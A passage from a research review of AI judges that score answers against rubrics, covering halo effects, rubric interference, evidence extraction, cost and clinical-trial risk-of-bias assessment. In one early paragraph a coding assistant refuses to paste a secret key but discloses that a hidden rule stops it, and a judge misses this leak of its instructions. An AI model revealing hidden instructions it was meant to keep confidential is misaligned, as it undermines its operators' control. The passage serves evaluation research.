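The best models were about as accurate as the annotators were before they settled their disagreements. Peng and colleagues had removed items that were ambiguous, called for a subjective preference or combined several conditions, so these results are for well-written items. The records of coding agents' work were about seven times as long as the research reports, which probably explains some of the lower scores.

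Some of the remaining errors occur because the judge answers a different question from the one it was given. In one case, a user asked a coding assistant to paste a secret key. The assistant correctly refused, but explained that a hidden rule prevented it from sharing the key. The judge had to decide whether the assistant had avoided revealing its hidden instructions. It answered "yes" because the assistant had kept the key secret, even though the assistant had revealed the rule.

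A judge that is 95% accurate on each item will still get about one wrong in a list of 20, the typical length of Shen and colleagues' lists. If an answer has to meet every requirement, that one error can reverse the verdict, as it can under RoB 2's worst-domain rule.

Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged nearly 95% of individual requirements for research reports, but in *Time to REFLECT* it preferred the original report to the faulty one in only 32.5% of pairs. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the second test counts ties as failures and its faults were often tiny. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that models are much better at checking a stated requirement than at noticing a fault they haven't been told to look for.

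That would explain most of the results in this section. Decomposition helps when the list of criteria includes what should change the verdict, because it turns a fault the judge might overlook into a question it can usually answer. If completeness matters, some criteria have to come from what a full answer would contain, as they did in reference-splitting and the legal study. If only false statements matter, checking the answer's own claims is enough. When nobody knows in advance what could go wrong, a list will direct the judge's attention to other things, and an overall score that takes the same qualities into account may be just as accurate and cost less.

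## Should a judge score the criteria one at a time or together?

Separate calls for each criterion are worth paying for when someone will use the individual scores, or when the judge is a small model. When a stronger model's answers are only used to compute a total, one call for all the criteria costs less and has been about as accurate.

The worry about scoring criteria together comes from research on people. A teacher who admires an essay's argument may mark its grammar generously without checking it closely. This is the halo effect, in which a general impression, or the rating on one criterion, influences the ratings on others. The psychologist Edward Thorndike documented it in 1920, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites his work as a reason to judge criteria separately.

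When the halo effect is strong, scoring ten criteria gives little more information than scoring one. By Shen and colleagues' formula for overlapping criteria, ten criteria whose errors correlate at 0.9 give only as much information as 1.1 independent criteria.

Similar scores across criteria don't prove a halo effect, because people who argue well often write grammatically too. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, show how hard the two explanations are to separate in second-language writing. GPT-4.1's overall scores correlated more strongly with the reference scores for complexity (0.927) than its complexity scores did (0.848). They suggest a halo effect as one explanation, alongside real links between the skills. If the reference scores also have a halo effect, a judge that isolates complexity properly will look worse than one that doesn't.

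### Measuring halo in AI judges

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam. In each call, a judge scored an essay on all five official competencies, each from 0 to 200 in steps of 40.

To separate halo from real skill, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. For example, if the model predicts 120 for both grammar and argument and the judge gives 160 for both, each residual is 40. When a judge's residuals rise and fall together across many essays, its scores share something that the model's estimate of quality doesn't explain.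 A judge's residual halo is the average correlation between residuals over the ten possible pairs of the five competencies.

The mean correlation between residuals for the 12 judges was 0.264, ranging from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. If we treat the residuals as errors, five scores with a correlation of 0.264 carry about as much information as 2.4 independent scores. This figure is rough because a judge whose scores are all higher than predicted may be right about the essay.

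The planned comparison with people suggested that AI judges have more halo. Trained raters of English essays in another collection, ASAP, had an average halo of 0.148. The AI judges' figure was 0.116 higher, just above the registered margin of 0.10. But the two groups had scored different essays, in different languages, on different criteria, so Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges score two sets of the ASAP essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed the human and AI scores together.

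| ASAP essays | AI judges: range (median) | The two human raters, analysed with the judges | Human raters, analysed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.26 |

The result reversed. No AI judge had more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set.

The last two columns are a reason to distrust the reversal too. The same people's ratings show far more halo when the analysis includes the AI judges. One likely cause is that 11 of the 13 raters were then AI models, so the estimate of each essay's quality leaned towards the models' view. A person who liked an essay more than the models did would get positive residuals on every trait, and the statistic would count that as halo even if the person was right. Sunkavalli also ran this check after seeing the first result, and considers the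 question unresolved. AI judges do show some halo, but nobody has shown that they have more of it than trained people.

Scoring each competency in a separate call reduced residual halo for five of the six cheaper judges tested this way on 125 of the Portuguese essays. The median across the six fell from 0.31 to 0.16. By the same rough formula, the five scores went from being equivalent to 2.2 independent scores to 3.0. Some halo is likely to remain with separate calls, because the judge still reads the whole essay each time and can form an overall impression of it. The scores became less alike, which matters to a student who wants to know what to work on, but that alone doesn't make them more accurate.

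### When other criteria change a verdict

When a judge scores criteria together, its verdict on one may also depend on which others are in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. The researchers had four open-weight models judge each criterion alone, then judge up to ten in a single call, and counted how many verdicts stayed the same. They used medical conversations with yes-or-no criteria (HealthBench), scientific answers with graded criteria (ResearchQA) and general answers graded on three fixed skills (FLASK).

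The table shows the share of verdicts that stayed the same, before and after a training remedy.

| Model | HealthBench: before, after | ResearchQA: before, after | FLASK: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82%, 87% | 77%, 91% | 72%, 81% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87%, 90% | 77%, 90% | 72%, 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89%, 88% | 72%, 88% | 70%, 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73%, 83% | 71%, 85% | 61%, 72% |

Random variation explains little of this, since every model agreed with itself at least 98% of the time when it repeated an evaluation.

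Even Qwen3-32B kept all its verdicts on only 36% of the HealthBench conversations. This is the paper's headline figure, and it is consistent with a modest rate of change in individual verdicts. If one verdict in nine changes, independently of the others, all ten verdicts on a list will stay the same only about 30% of the time.

Much of the interference seems to be a general sensitivity to the prompt. For Qwen3-32B, going from one criterion to the full list changed 11% of the HealthBench verdicts and 28% of the ResearchQA scores. Shuffling the list changed about as many (10% and 26%), as did adding criteria from unrelated conversations (11% and 27%).

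Longer lists of criteria affected graded scores more than they affected yes-or-no verdicts. As the list grew from two criteria to eight, the average gap between Qwen3-32B's ResearchQA scores and its separate scores rose from 0.20 to 0.36 points. Its agreement on HealthBench fell only slightly, from 89.5% to 88.4%.

Interference can also push scores apart, which a halo effect wouldn't do. One FLASK answer filled a blank in a sentence with "business ethics management" and cited no proper source. Qwen3-14B gave it 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when scoring the criteria separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factual support when scoring them together.

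The remedy, SARA, trains a model to judge each criterion in a list as it would if that criterion were the only one in the prompt. The model writes an evaluation covering the whole list, and a program splits it into one piece per criterion. A slowly updated copy of the model processes each piece with only that criterion in its prompt. Training moves the first model's word probabilities towards the copy's, so it requires no human labels. A second training term preserves the format of the output.

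On ResearchQA, the share of answers for which Qwen3-8B kept every score rose from 22% to 59%. Training on ResearchQA alone also raised Qwen3-14B's agreement on FLASK from 72% to 82%, but it did not help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. The trained models wrote longer evaluations, about 50% longer for Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, which offsets part of the saving from using one call. The HealthBench figures probably come from only about 50 conversations, a tenth of the set.

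SARA treats the separate verdicts as correct, but the evidence for that is weak. Before training, two of the four models agreed with GPT-4.1's HealthBench verdicts more often when scoring criteria separately than when scoring them together, and the other two agreed less often. No gap exceeded 4.4 percentage points. The paper reports that training preserved or improved agreement with GPT-4.1, but its table shows that Qwen3-8B's agreement when scoring criteria together fell from 77.3% to 73.1%.

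### Accuracy and cost

Rao and Callison-Burch give the best comparison of accuracy because they used human labels. They mainly study decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text and always read the whole rubric in one request. To compare these fairly with language models, they ran three cheaper language models on 5,003 judgments, scoring the criteria both one at a time and together. The judgments covered nine data sets, including chemistry answers, medical replies, essays and dialogues.

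| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, one criterion at a time | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
| Cost, whole rubric | $1.01 | $11.52 | $3.40 |
| Change in accuracy with the whole rubric (percentage points) | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| The same, without the ELLIPSE essays | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Verdicts that differed between the two methods | 24% | 12% | 23% |
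| Verdicts that differed when the whole-rubric call was repeated | 14% | 7% | 12% |

(The last row comes from a repeat of about a tenth of the material.)

Of the 27 comparisons, one for each combination of judge and data set, only two remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Both favoured the whole rubric on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English. Luna's accuracy rose from 14% to 20% and Gemini's from 30% to 36%. Both judges were far too harsh when scoring one criterion at a time, and less harsh when they read the whole rubric. The gains may have little to do with telling the traits apart, since Luna became less accurate on cohesion while improving on syntax and vocabulary. If ELLIPSE's human raters scored all the traits after one reading, their scores may also contain a halo effect that whole-rubric judging happens to match.

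Scoring the criteria together instead of one at a time changed more verdicts than a simple rerun did, so these judges were affected by which criteria they saw together. But the changes mostly cancelled out. The whole-rubric runs were done eight days after the others, so an unannounced model update could account for some of the difference.

Judging one criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many requests as judging them together, but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the cost is for the text the judge writes, and it writes a verdict and an explanation for every criterion either way. Discounts for repeated prompt text also lowered the cost for two of the three judges.

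Two other experiments favour separate calls, with qualifications. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two open-weight judges on medical and scientific answers. Putting all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, was affected most and became more likely to mark criteria as met, especially those in the early and middle parts of the list. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority vote of three stronger models, which may share the judges' errors.

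*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also found that judging one criterion at a time was more accurate, but its test favours that result. The researchers kept only criteria on which four models had disagreed when reading the whole list, so at least one whole-list verdict on each criterion was wrong. For more than half of these criteria, the label treated as correct is the answer the same models agreed on when they judged the criterion alone.

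In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, judges that gave the verdict before the written critique were the most accurate in five of eight settings. They suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to the wrong verdict. But Pan and colleagues found that explicit reasoning improved accuracy, so putting the verdict first isn't a safe general rule. Replacing true-or-false verdicts with scores from 0 to 10 did not consistently improve accuracy.

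Judges also supply rewards for training other models, and ties are a problem there. Zhang and colleagues had the model in training write eight answers to each question and learn from the differences in their rewards, so it learned nothing from a question when all eight rewards were the same. When Qwen2.5-3B judged all the criteria together, the share of science questions with eight identical rewards rose from 5% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 34% for another. Even so, the models trained with whole-list judging scored higher than those trained with one-at-a-time judging in six of 16 comparisons, so the harm to the final result was limited.

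### When to pay for separate calls

Scoring each criterion in a separate call improves stability most for graded criteria, such as clarity or factual support. It helps less with narrow yes-or-no criteria, at least with a capable judge. Stability matters if a team will later add or drop criteria, because the remaining scores may then change even though the answers haven't. It also matters under a worst-domain rule, where one changed verdict can reverse the result. A team that doesn't want to pay for separate calls can at least keep the list of criteria and its order fixed.

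Some questions shouldn't be fully separated. Whether one of RoB 2's follow-up questions applies depends on earlier answers, which a judge given that question alone wouldn't have. Using one call per domain would keep linked questions together and require five calls instead of up to 22.

Scoring criteria separately will add more to the cost of judging long documents than the modest amount Rao and Callison-Burch measured. The longest text they graded had 1,114 words, while a trial report is usually several times longer, and asking 22 questions separately means sending it 22 times. Providers charge less for an opening that many prompts share, but their prompts put the criterion before the text, so the text rarely qualified for the discount. Putting the document first and the criterion last should make separate calls much cheaper.

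## What happens when the judge sees only the extracted evidence?

In the most direct test, AI judges that saw only a written record of the evidence agreed with people less often than judges that could read the source. They also changed their verdicts more often when the order of the two answers was swapped. Asking judges to write down the evidence did no harm as long as they could still read the source. Extracted evidence can help, however, when the judge reads the source badly, as with a long series of screenshots.

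### Taking the answers away

Singh's four versions of the judging task differ mainly in what the judge can see when it gives its verdict. Singh took 1,500 comparisons in equal numbers from three collections of human ratings. HelpSteer3 has pairs of responses to a conversation. Singh paired the FeedbackQA passages that people had rated highest and lowest as answers to a question, and took pairs of responses from CoVal where a strict majority of raters had preferred the same one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each judged every comparison in all four versions, with the answers in both orders, for a total of 24,000 judgments.

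| | Standard | Structured | Evidence lock | Stricter lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| What the final call sees | Context and both answers | Context and both answers | One record covering both answers | Two separate assessments |
| Agreement with people, Claude | 75.3% | 76.0% | 71.7% | 67.3% |
| Agreement with people, GPT-5 | 75.8% | 75.6% | 70.0% | 69.2% |
| Verdicts that changed with the order, Claude | 10.9% | 9.4% | 18.9% | 18.6% |
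| Verdicts that changed with the order, GPT-5 | 8.3% | 7.8% | 15.9% | 12.7% |
| Tokens written per judgment, Claude | 1,279 | 1,864 | 4,183 | 6,825 |

(The order figures for the structured version and the stricter lock come from adding Singh's published differences to the standard figures, so they may be off by 0.1.)

The structured version is the fairest comparison for the lock, because both require the judge to write down criteria and evidence. With the lock, agreement was 4.3 percentage points lower than with the structured version for Claude (95% interval 2.8 to 5.7) and 5.6 points lower for GPT-5 (4.2 to 7.0). Inconsistency between the two orders was 9.5 points higher for Claude and 8.0 points higher for GPT-5. Agreement differed by less than a point between the structured version and standard judging, so requesting evidence in a single call had little effect on agreement.

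Singh's explanation is that the record leaves out information the verdict needs, and the final call can't recover it. Suppose a user asks for a short explanation of tides for a ten-year-old. Answer A is accurate and thorough, while B is slightly simplified and much easier to follow. The record might list three correct facts for A, and two correct facts and an imprecise statement for B. The final call receives neither the answers nor the request, so it will probably choose A unless the record mentions the child's age.

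A further analysis of Claude's explanations fits this account. A model compared them with the reasons people had given for their preferences. Claude's explanation included the decisive reason in 72.1% of cases with the structured version, 65.2% with the lock and 62.1% with the stricter lock. The share of unsupported claims hardly changed, so under the locks Claude seems to have missed more of what mattered without inventing more. No person checked the model's labels, and the analysis covered only Claude.

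### What the experiment leaves open

Singh points out that the lock adds a call, freezes the record, separates extraction from decision and removes the source, so the design can't show which change caused the harm. The ban on naming a winner in the first call may also matter. In the structured version, the judge compares the answers on the decisive criterion before choosing. A locked record may list an error in each answer without indicating that one is trivial and the other ruins the answer.

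A version in which the second call sees both the record and the answers would help separate these explanations. If agreement recovered, the missing source would be the likely cause. Singh recommends this arrangement for practical use but did not test it.

Ties could also account for some of the loss. The judge could answer "tie", but people had preferred one answer in every comparison, so a tie always counted as wrong. A record that made two answers look alike would produce more ties. If the locked judge called ties on 5% of all comparisons and would otherwise have judged those correctly, agreement would fall by five points. Tie rates for each version would show how much of the loss came from ties rather than from preferring the worse answer.

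Human preferences are also an imperfect target, since they can reflect noise or different ideas of quality. The order results need no human labels, but they may partly reflect random variation. Both models respond somewhat differently when a call is repeated, and a process with two or three calls has more chances to vary. Without repeated runs in the same order, it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the order itself. In the stricter lock, the model assessed each answer without seeing the other, so their order could influence only the final call. Claude's verdicts still changed about as often as with the ordinary lock.

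Both judges did worse in all three collections when they saw only the extracted evidence, so the loss is unlikely to be an accident of one data set. Compared with standard judging, the two judges' performance fell by 2.4 and 4.2 points on HelpSteer3, 4.5 and 5.9 on FeedbackQA, and 3.8 and 7.2 on CoVal. The loss was smallest on HelpSteer3, which had the longest texts, but even there the median pair of answers was only 3,128 characters, or about 500 words. A capable model can read that much without help, so a summary could save it little effort and might lose something.

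### Passages from a trial report

Trial reports are much longer, and models often receive only parts of them. The ROBOTO2 data set covers 521 trials in children. Chintalapati and colleagues tested four models on the 245 that experts had assessed without AI assistance. Each model answered RoB 2's signalling questions from the full paper, from the one, three or five passages that a search program ranked as most relevant, or from a passage that an expert had marked as evidence.

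| What the model could read | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieved passage | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Three retrieved passages | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Five retrieved passages | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| The expert's passage | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Full paper | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | – |

The scores are micro-F1, which is normally the share of questions answered correctly when each has a single correct answer. The paper must have calculated it differently, because Claude's 0.71 is lower than its score in all five domains (0.77 to 0.88). Averaging the domain scores instead gives Claude 0.82 with the full paper, 0.80 with five passages and 0.75 with the expert's passage, so the three conditions rank in the same order.

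These passages are exact copies, whereas Singh's records also reword the source. The lower scores with retrieved passages therefore suggest that leaving text out hurts performance even when the remaining text is unchanged. The exception was GPT-3.5, the oldest model, which did worse with more passages, apparently because the longer input hurt it more than the extra evidence helped.

Claude scored higher with the full paper than with the experts' passages, but those passages were not ideal evidence. The experts marked a passage for only 442 of the 4,403 questions, and never more than one per question. Nearly half of the 442 questions concern randomization, and only 11 concern selective reporting. The scores for the experts' passages therefore cover a small and unusual set of questions, while the other scores cover all 4,403.

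A single passage is also often too little evidence. To work out whether nearly all patients provided data, a reviewer needs the number randomized and the number analysed, which may be pages apart. A model that sees only one paragraph also can't establish that "no information" is the right answer, because a detail missing from that paragraph may appear elsewhere in the trial report.

The search results suggest the same gaps in the labels. The top five passages included the expert's choice only 52% of the time, yet Claude scored about as well with them as with the expert's passage. Other passages must often have contained useful evidence, unless Claude was guessing the usual answer to each question. Chintalapati and colleagues consider incomplete labels the likely reason.

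The experts' answers are uncertain too. When two of them rated the same 20 trials, their kappa on the signalling questions was 0.40. Both were using ROBOTO2, so the model's suggestions may have increased their agreement. One tended to choose the more severe rating when a report was ambiguous, while the other often chose "low" if the available information seemed sufficient.

People who used ROBOTO2 could return to the paper and add passages themselves. Across the 276 trials assessed with the tool, they did so for 356 questions but marked a retrieved passage as unhelpful for only 135. Marking passages was optional, so these counts are a rough guide, but they suggest that missing evidence was a bigger problem than irrelevant evidence. A judge that sees only the extracted evidence can't return to the paper to find what is missing.

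### When an extract helps

The strongest result in favour of extraction comes from *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which studied AI agents that use websites by looking at the screen and clicking. It tested whether the agents had seen the evidence for their answers. One agent reported what the health site WebMD says about burnout, although its search had returned only loosely related pages, such as one about "diabetes burnout". To catch this, a judge has to check the answer against screenshots from up to 50 steps.

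In their method, the judge first lists the visible text and other relevant details in the screenshots. It then checks whether this list supports the agent's claims and the requirements that people wrote for each task. With the same judge and agent runs, agreement with people was 89% to 97% when the judge used the list and 58% to 72% when it used the screenshots directly. Agreement improved for both short and long runs.

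This effect is far larger than Singh's and in the opposite direction, probably partly because the model reads text better than it reads dozens of images at once. The tasks also differ. People had written down in advance what the agent needed to see, such as a product's price and dimensions, so the judge had to find specific facts. Singh's judge had to discover what made one answer better than another, and it might not have been clear during the first call which details would matter.

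Extraction still caused some errors. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the extracted list omitted the relevant visual details, so the later steps had nothing to check the answer against. Singh describes the same failure, but here it did less harm than reading all the screenshots at once.

A small extract can also be nearly enough when the judge is checking specific claims. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested a judge on 166 answers that AI systems had written from retrieved passages. When the judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 90.8% of the errors people had marked, compared with 92.7% when it saw the whole source. But false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, presumably because some correct statements had their support elsewhere in the source.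 The result missed the target the researchers had set beforehand.

Kumar and colleagues also had a judge restate the source in its own words before assessing summaries. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.5%, even though the restatements were mostly faithful. It fell further when the judge restated the scoring instructions instead, so the extra writing may have caused the drop. Copying out the relevant sentences is a safer way to shorten a source than restating it, at least when the claims being checked indicate which sentences are relevant.

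### Delaying the verdict without hiding the evidence

*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) proposes a less drastic way to keep first impressions from taking over. Its "mediating assessments protocol" is meant for choices such as whether to buy a competitor. The company first lists the few things that the decision depends on, such as cost savings and hidden liabilities. A team then rates how strongly the evidence on each one favours the deal, ignoring the others. Board members review the ratings one by one, and discuss the deal as a whole only after they have finished, with all the ratings on display. They have read the evidence behind each rating and can change any they think is wrong. Singh's lock also delays the overall judgment, but it withholds the material that the judgment should be based on.

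The idea comes from interviews of Israeli army recruits. In 1956 Kahneman replaced interviewers' overall ratings with separate scores for six traits, and the average of the six predicted recruits' performance better than the old ratings had. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best. The interviewers had met the recruits, so their intuitive ratings could include things the six scores had missed. There is much less evidence for the protocol itself. One venture capital firm said it had led to some better investments, but Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony write that its quantitative effects "will take years to assess". For an AI judge, the nearest equivalent to the interviewer's intuitive rating would be a final model call that receives the ratings, the evidence and the source together.

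### A better verdict or one that others can check

A written record of the evidence can be used to improve the verdict or to let other people check it. Singh's results count against limiting the judge to the record as a way to improve the verdict. But the limit does make the verdict easier to check, because the judge learns about the two answers only from the record, and a colleague can read the same record. An ordinary judge that lists evidence and then chooses may have relied on something it never listed.

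Like the judge, a colleague who has only the record cannot see what it leaves out. In Kumar and colleagues' example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system answered that the passages it had retrieved did not give a cost. The answer seems suitably cautious, and a judge that saw the answer without the passages found no error in three attempts. But one of the passages gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. If a record left that passage out, a colleague reading the record would approve the answer too.

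In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) measured how much a reader can miss by seeing only a record of the evidence. Their AI agent reviews scientific papers section by section and logs claims, questions and findings. Every strength or weakness in its final review must cite log entries. Two people checked 120 of these points, first against the log and then against the papers.

The cited entries supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper. Some unfaithful entries had a number from the wrong row or column of a table, and others included an explanation that the paper never gave. Of the 120 points, 84.2% passed both checks, so about 19 failed. Someone who compared the review only with the log would have found two of these failures, and would have needed the papers to find the other 17 or so.

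A program can catch some errors of this kind by checking that every quotation appears in the source. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) built a fact-checking procedure around this check in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* Two models propose quotations for and against a claim, and a program confirms that each is genuine. A third model judges what each quotation shows, without being told which side it was meant to support. A fixed rule then derives the verdict from the remaining quotations, or the procedure abstains.

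A single small model that read all the evidence and gave a verdict directly was right on 186 of 300 claims. The procedure alone was right on only 153 to 164, depending on which models filled the roles, because it abstained on almost half the claims. When it reached a verdict, it was right 77% to 81% of the time. A verdict can therefore have genuine quotations and a valid derivation and still be wrong. Pavlíček and colleagues say the record shows why the procedure permits a verdict, not that the verdict is true.

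The procedure did better as a supplement. There were 195 correct answers when its verdict was used where it had one and the single model's verdict was used otherwise. Asking the single model five times and taking the majority gave 196 at a similar cost. The structure improved accuracy no more than repetition did, but for about half of the claims it provided quotations that someone could check. Those quotations may be reason enough for a team that has to defend its verdicts to choose the procedure.

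A record that people can't check against the source may be worse than none. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than those who saw none. Retrieved passages were a safer aid. A correct verdict can also come with a poor record of the evidence. In the risk-of-bias test by Huang and colleagues, 32% to 48% of each model's answers matched the reviewers' verdict but cited evidence that overlapped too little with the reviewers' own. Some of those citations may be good alternatives, but someone would have to open the trial reports to find out.

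The two purposes don't have to conflict if the source stays available. Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and required the judge to cite one for each error it reported. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors the judge found fell by only 0.5 percentage points. The judge could still read the whole source, and a colleague could look up each citation in seconds.

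A team could also take its verdict from a judge that sees the source, then test the extracted record by having a second call reach a verdict from the record alone. If the two verdicts differ, the record may lack something that mattered, and a person can look for it in the source. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the record is complete, because both calls could have missed the same thing.

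## Does higher agreement mean that the verdicts are right?

Higher agreement alone doesn't mean the verdicts are right. A rule that marks every trial "some concerns" always agrees with a copy of itself, but nobody could use it to decide which trials to trust.

When reviewers use all three ratings, this rule agrees with them exactly as often as expected by chance, so its kappa is 0. It can still score well on raw agreement. On the assignment trials in the Lanzhou study, it would have matched the reviewers more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

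A useless rule can still get a high kappa if its answers vary. Suppose a program rates a trial's risk of bias "low" if the first author's surname begins with a letter from A to M, and "high" otherwise. Two copies of the program would agree on every trial, with a kappa of 1, but the ratings would have nothing to do with bias. Low agreement does count against a set of ratings, since two raters who disagree about a trial can't both be right, but high agreement only removes that objection.

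### Twenty-five scales and 17 trials

Before Cochrane introduced RoB 1 in 2008, many reviewers scored trials on numerical quality scales. A scale awards points for features such as random assignment and blinding, and the total determines whether a trial counts as high quality.

In 1999 Jüni and colleagues tested whether the choice of scale mattered. They took 17 trials comparing low-molecular-weight heparin with standard heparin for preventing blood clots after surgery. They sorted the trials into high and low quality with each of 25 scales, then pooled the results of each group.

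With six of the scales, the trials rated high-quality showed no significant advantage for low-molecular-weight heparin, while those rated low-quality showed that it protected patients better. A reviewer who used one of these scales might conclude that the benefit was an artefact of poor research. With seven other scales, only the high-quality trials showed a benefit, which supports the opposite conclusion. With the remaining 12, both groups of trials had similar results. Depending on the scale, the relative risk of a clot in the high-quality trials ranged from 0.63 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.90) to 0.90 (0.67 to 1.21).

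Good reliability would not have prevented this, because two people can agree when using one scale and still reach a different conclusion from two people using another. *Evaluating the role of quality assessment of primary studies in systematic reviews* found the same problem in cancer research, using only scales with established estimates of reliability and validity. In a review of head and neck cancer, 2 comparisons came from high-quality studies according to one scale, and 14 did according to two others.

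Totals can mislead because every point counts the same, and some scales award points for things that have little to do with bias. *Quality of studies included* gives the examples of calculating the required sample size in advance, which concerns precision, and clearly describing who could join the trial, which concerns applicability. On a ten-point scale that included both, a trial that lacked only these two features would score 8, the same as a trial that lacked only concealment and blinding.

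Jüni and colleagues concluded that reviewers should assess each relevant aspect of a trial separately, as RoB 1 and RoB 2 later required. Their evidence against total scores was stronger than their evidence for this alternative. They examined three aspects, and only unblinded outcome assessment had a significant association with the trials' results, exaggerating the benefit by 35% (confidence interval 1% to 57%). Allocation concealment and the handling of dropouts had no significant association. Even if none of the three had mattered, the chance of at least one significant result would have been about 14%.

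### Do flawed trials report larger effects?

According to Higgins and colleagues, RoB 2's domains are based on both theory and empirical evidence. The evidence has to come from many trials, because researchers don't know a treatment's true effect and so can't see the distortion in a single result. Within each meta-analysis, which pools trials of the same treatment, they compare the trials that had a safeguard against bias with those that lacked it. They then average the difference over many meta-analyses.

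The usual measure starts from the odds ratio, which is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. A ratio below 1 means the bad outcome is less likely with the treatment.

ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio in trials without the safeguard / odds ratio in trials with it

If the odds ratio is 0.80 in trials with good concealment and 0.72 in trials without it, dividing the second by the first gives 0.90, so the trials without good concealment exaggerate the benefit by 10%.

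*Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates* (2012), usually called BRANDO, combined seven earlier studies and covered 1,973 trials in 234 meta-analyses. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017) shared some of its researchers with BRANDO. It examined 2,443 trials in 228 meta-analyses, using the RoB 1 ratings that Cochrane reviewers had published. The table gives the ratios of odds ratios, with 95% intervals in brackets.

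| Problem or poor reporting in | BRANDO | Savović and colleagues | The same, adjusted for the other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | 0.89 (0.82 to 0.96) | 0.91 (0.86 to 0.98) | 0.95 (0.89 to 1.03) |
| Concealment | 0.93 (0.87 to 0.99) | 0.92 (0.86 to 0.98) | 0.96 (0.88 to 1.03) |
| Blinding | 0.87 (0.79 to 0.96) | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.93) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.94) |
| Missing data | – | 0.98 (0.92 to 1.05) | 1.01 (0.94 to 1.09) |

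Savović and colleagues say their results provide "some degree of validation" for RoB 1. Many review teams with different habits produced the ratings, yet in three of the four domains the trials they marked down reported larger effects. Savović and colleagues suspect that inconsistent rating weakened the associations, although the two studies' unadjusted figures are almost the same.

The validation is weaker for "high" ratings than for "low" ones. The researchers grouped "high" with "unclear", and "unclear" made up 94% of that group for random sequence and 90% for concealment. When they grouped "unclear" with "low" instead, only blinding was still clearly associated with larger effects. For the other domains, the results mostly support separating trials that reported good methods from trials that didn't report their methods.

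The results for deaths are also puzzling. In BRANDO, the exaggeration came mainly from trials with subjective outcomes, as one would expect if people's hopes and opinions caused it. But Savović and colleagues found a ratio of 0.83 for blinding, both for subjective outcomes and for deaths. Knowing who received the drug can't change how deaths are counted, though it might change how well staff care for each group. Some of the apparent effect of blinding may therefore come from other weaknesses that unblinded trials tend to share.

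An average distortion of about 10% is far too small to detect in one trial. The median trial in this study had 114 patients. If 30% of each group had a bad outcome, the 95% interval for the odds ratio would run from about 0.45 to 2.2. A shift from 1.0 to 0.9 is small compared with that range, so the result of such a trial can't show whether a reviewer rated it correctly.

### No average effect of blinding

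The evidence on blinding became less clear in 2020, when Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues published *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, known as MetaBLIND. The study covered 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses. The researchers read the trial reports and wrote to some of the investigators instead of relying on published ratings. They distinguished between blinding patients, healthcare providers and outcome assessors.

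| Who lacked blinding | Type of outcome | Meta-analyses | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Reported by patients | 18 | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Patients | Reported by blinded observers | 14 | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
| Healthcare providers | Providers' decisions, such as readmission | 29 | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Healthcare providers | Reported by blinded patients or observers | 13 | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.45) |
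| Outcome assessors | Subjective, reported by observers | 46 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| Trial not reported as double blind | Any intended benefit | 74 | 1.02 (0.90 to 1.13) |

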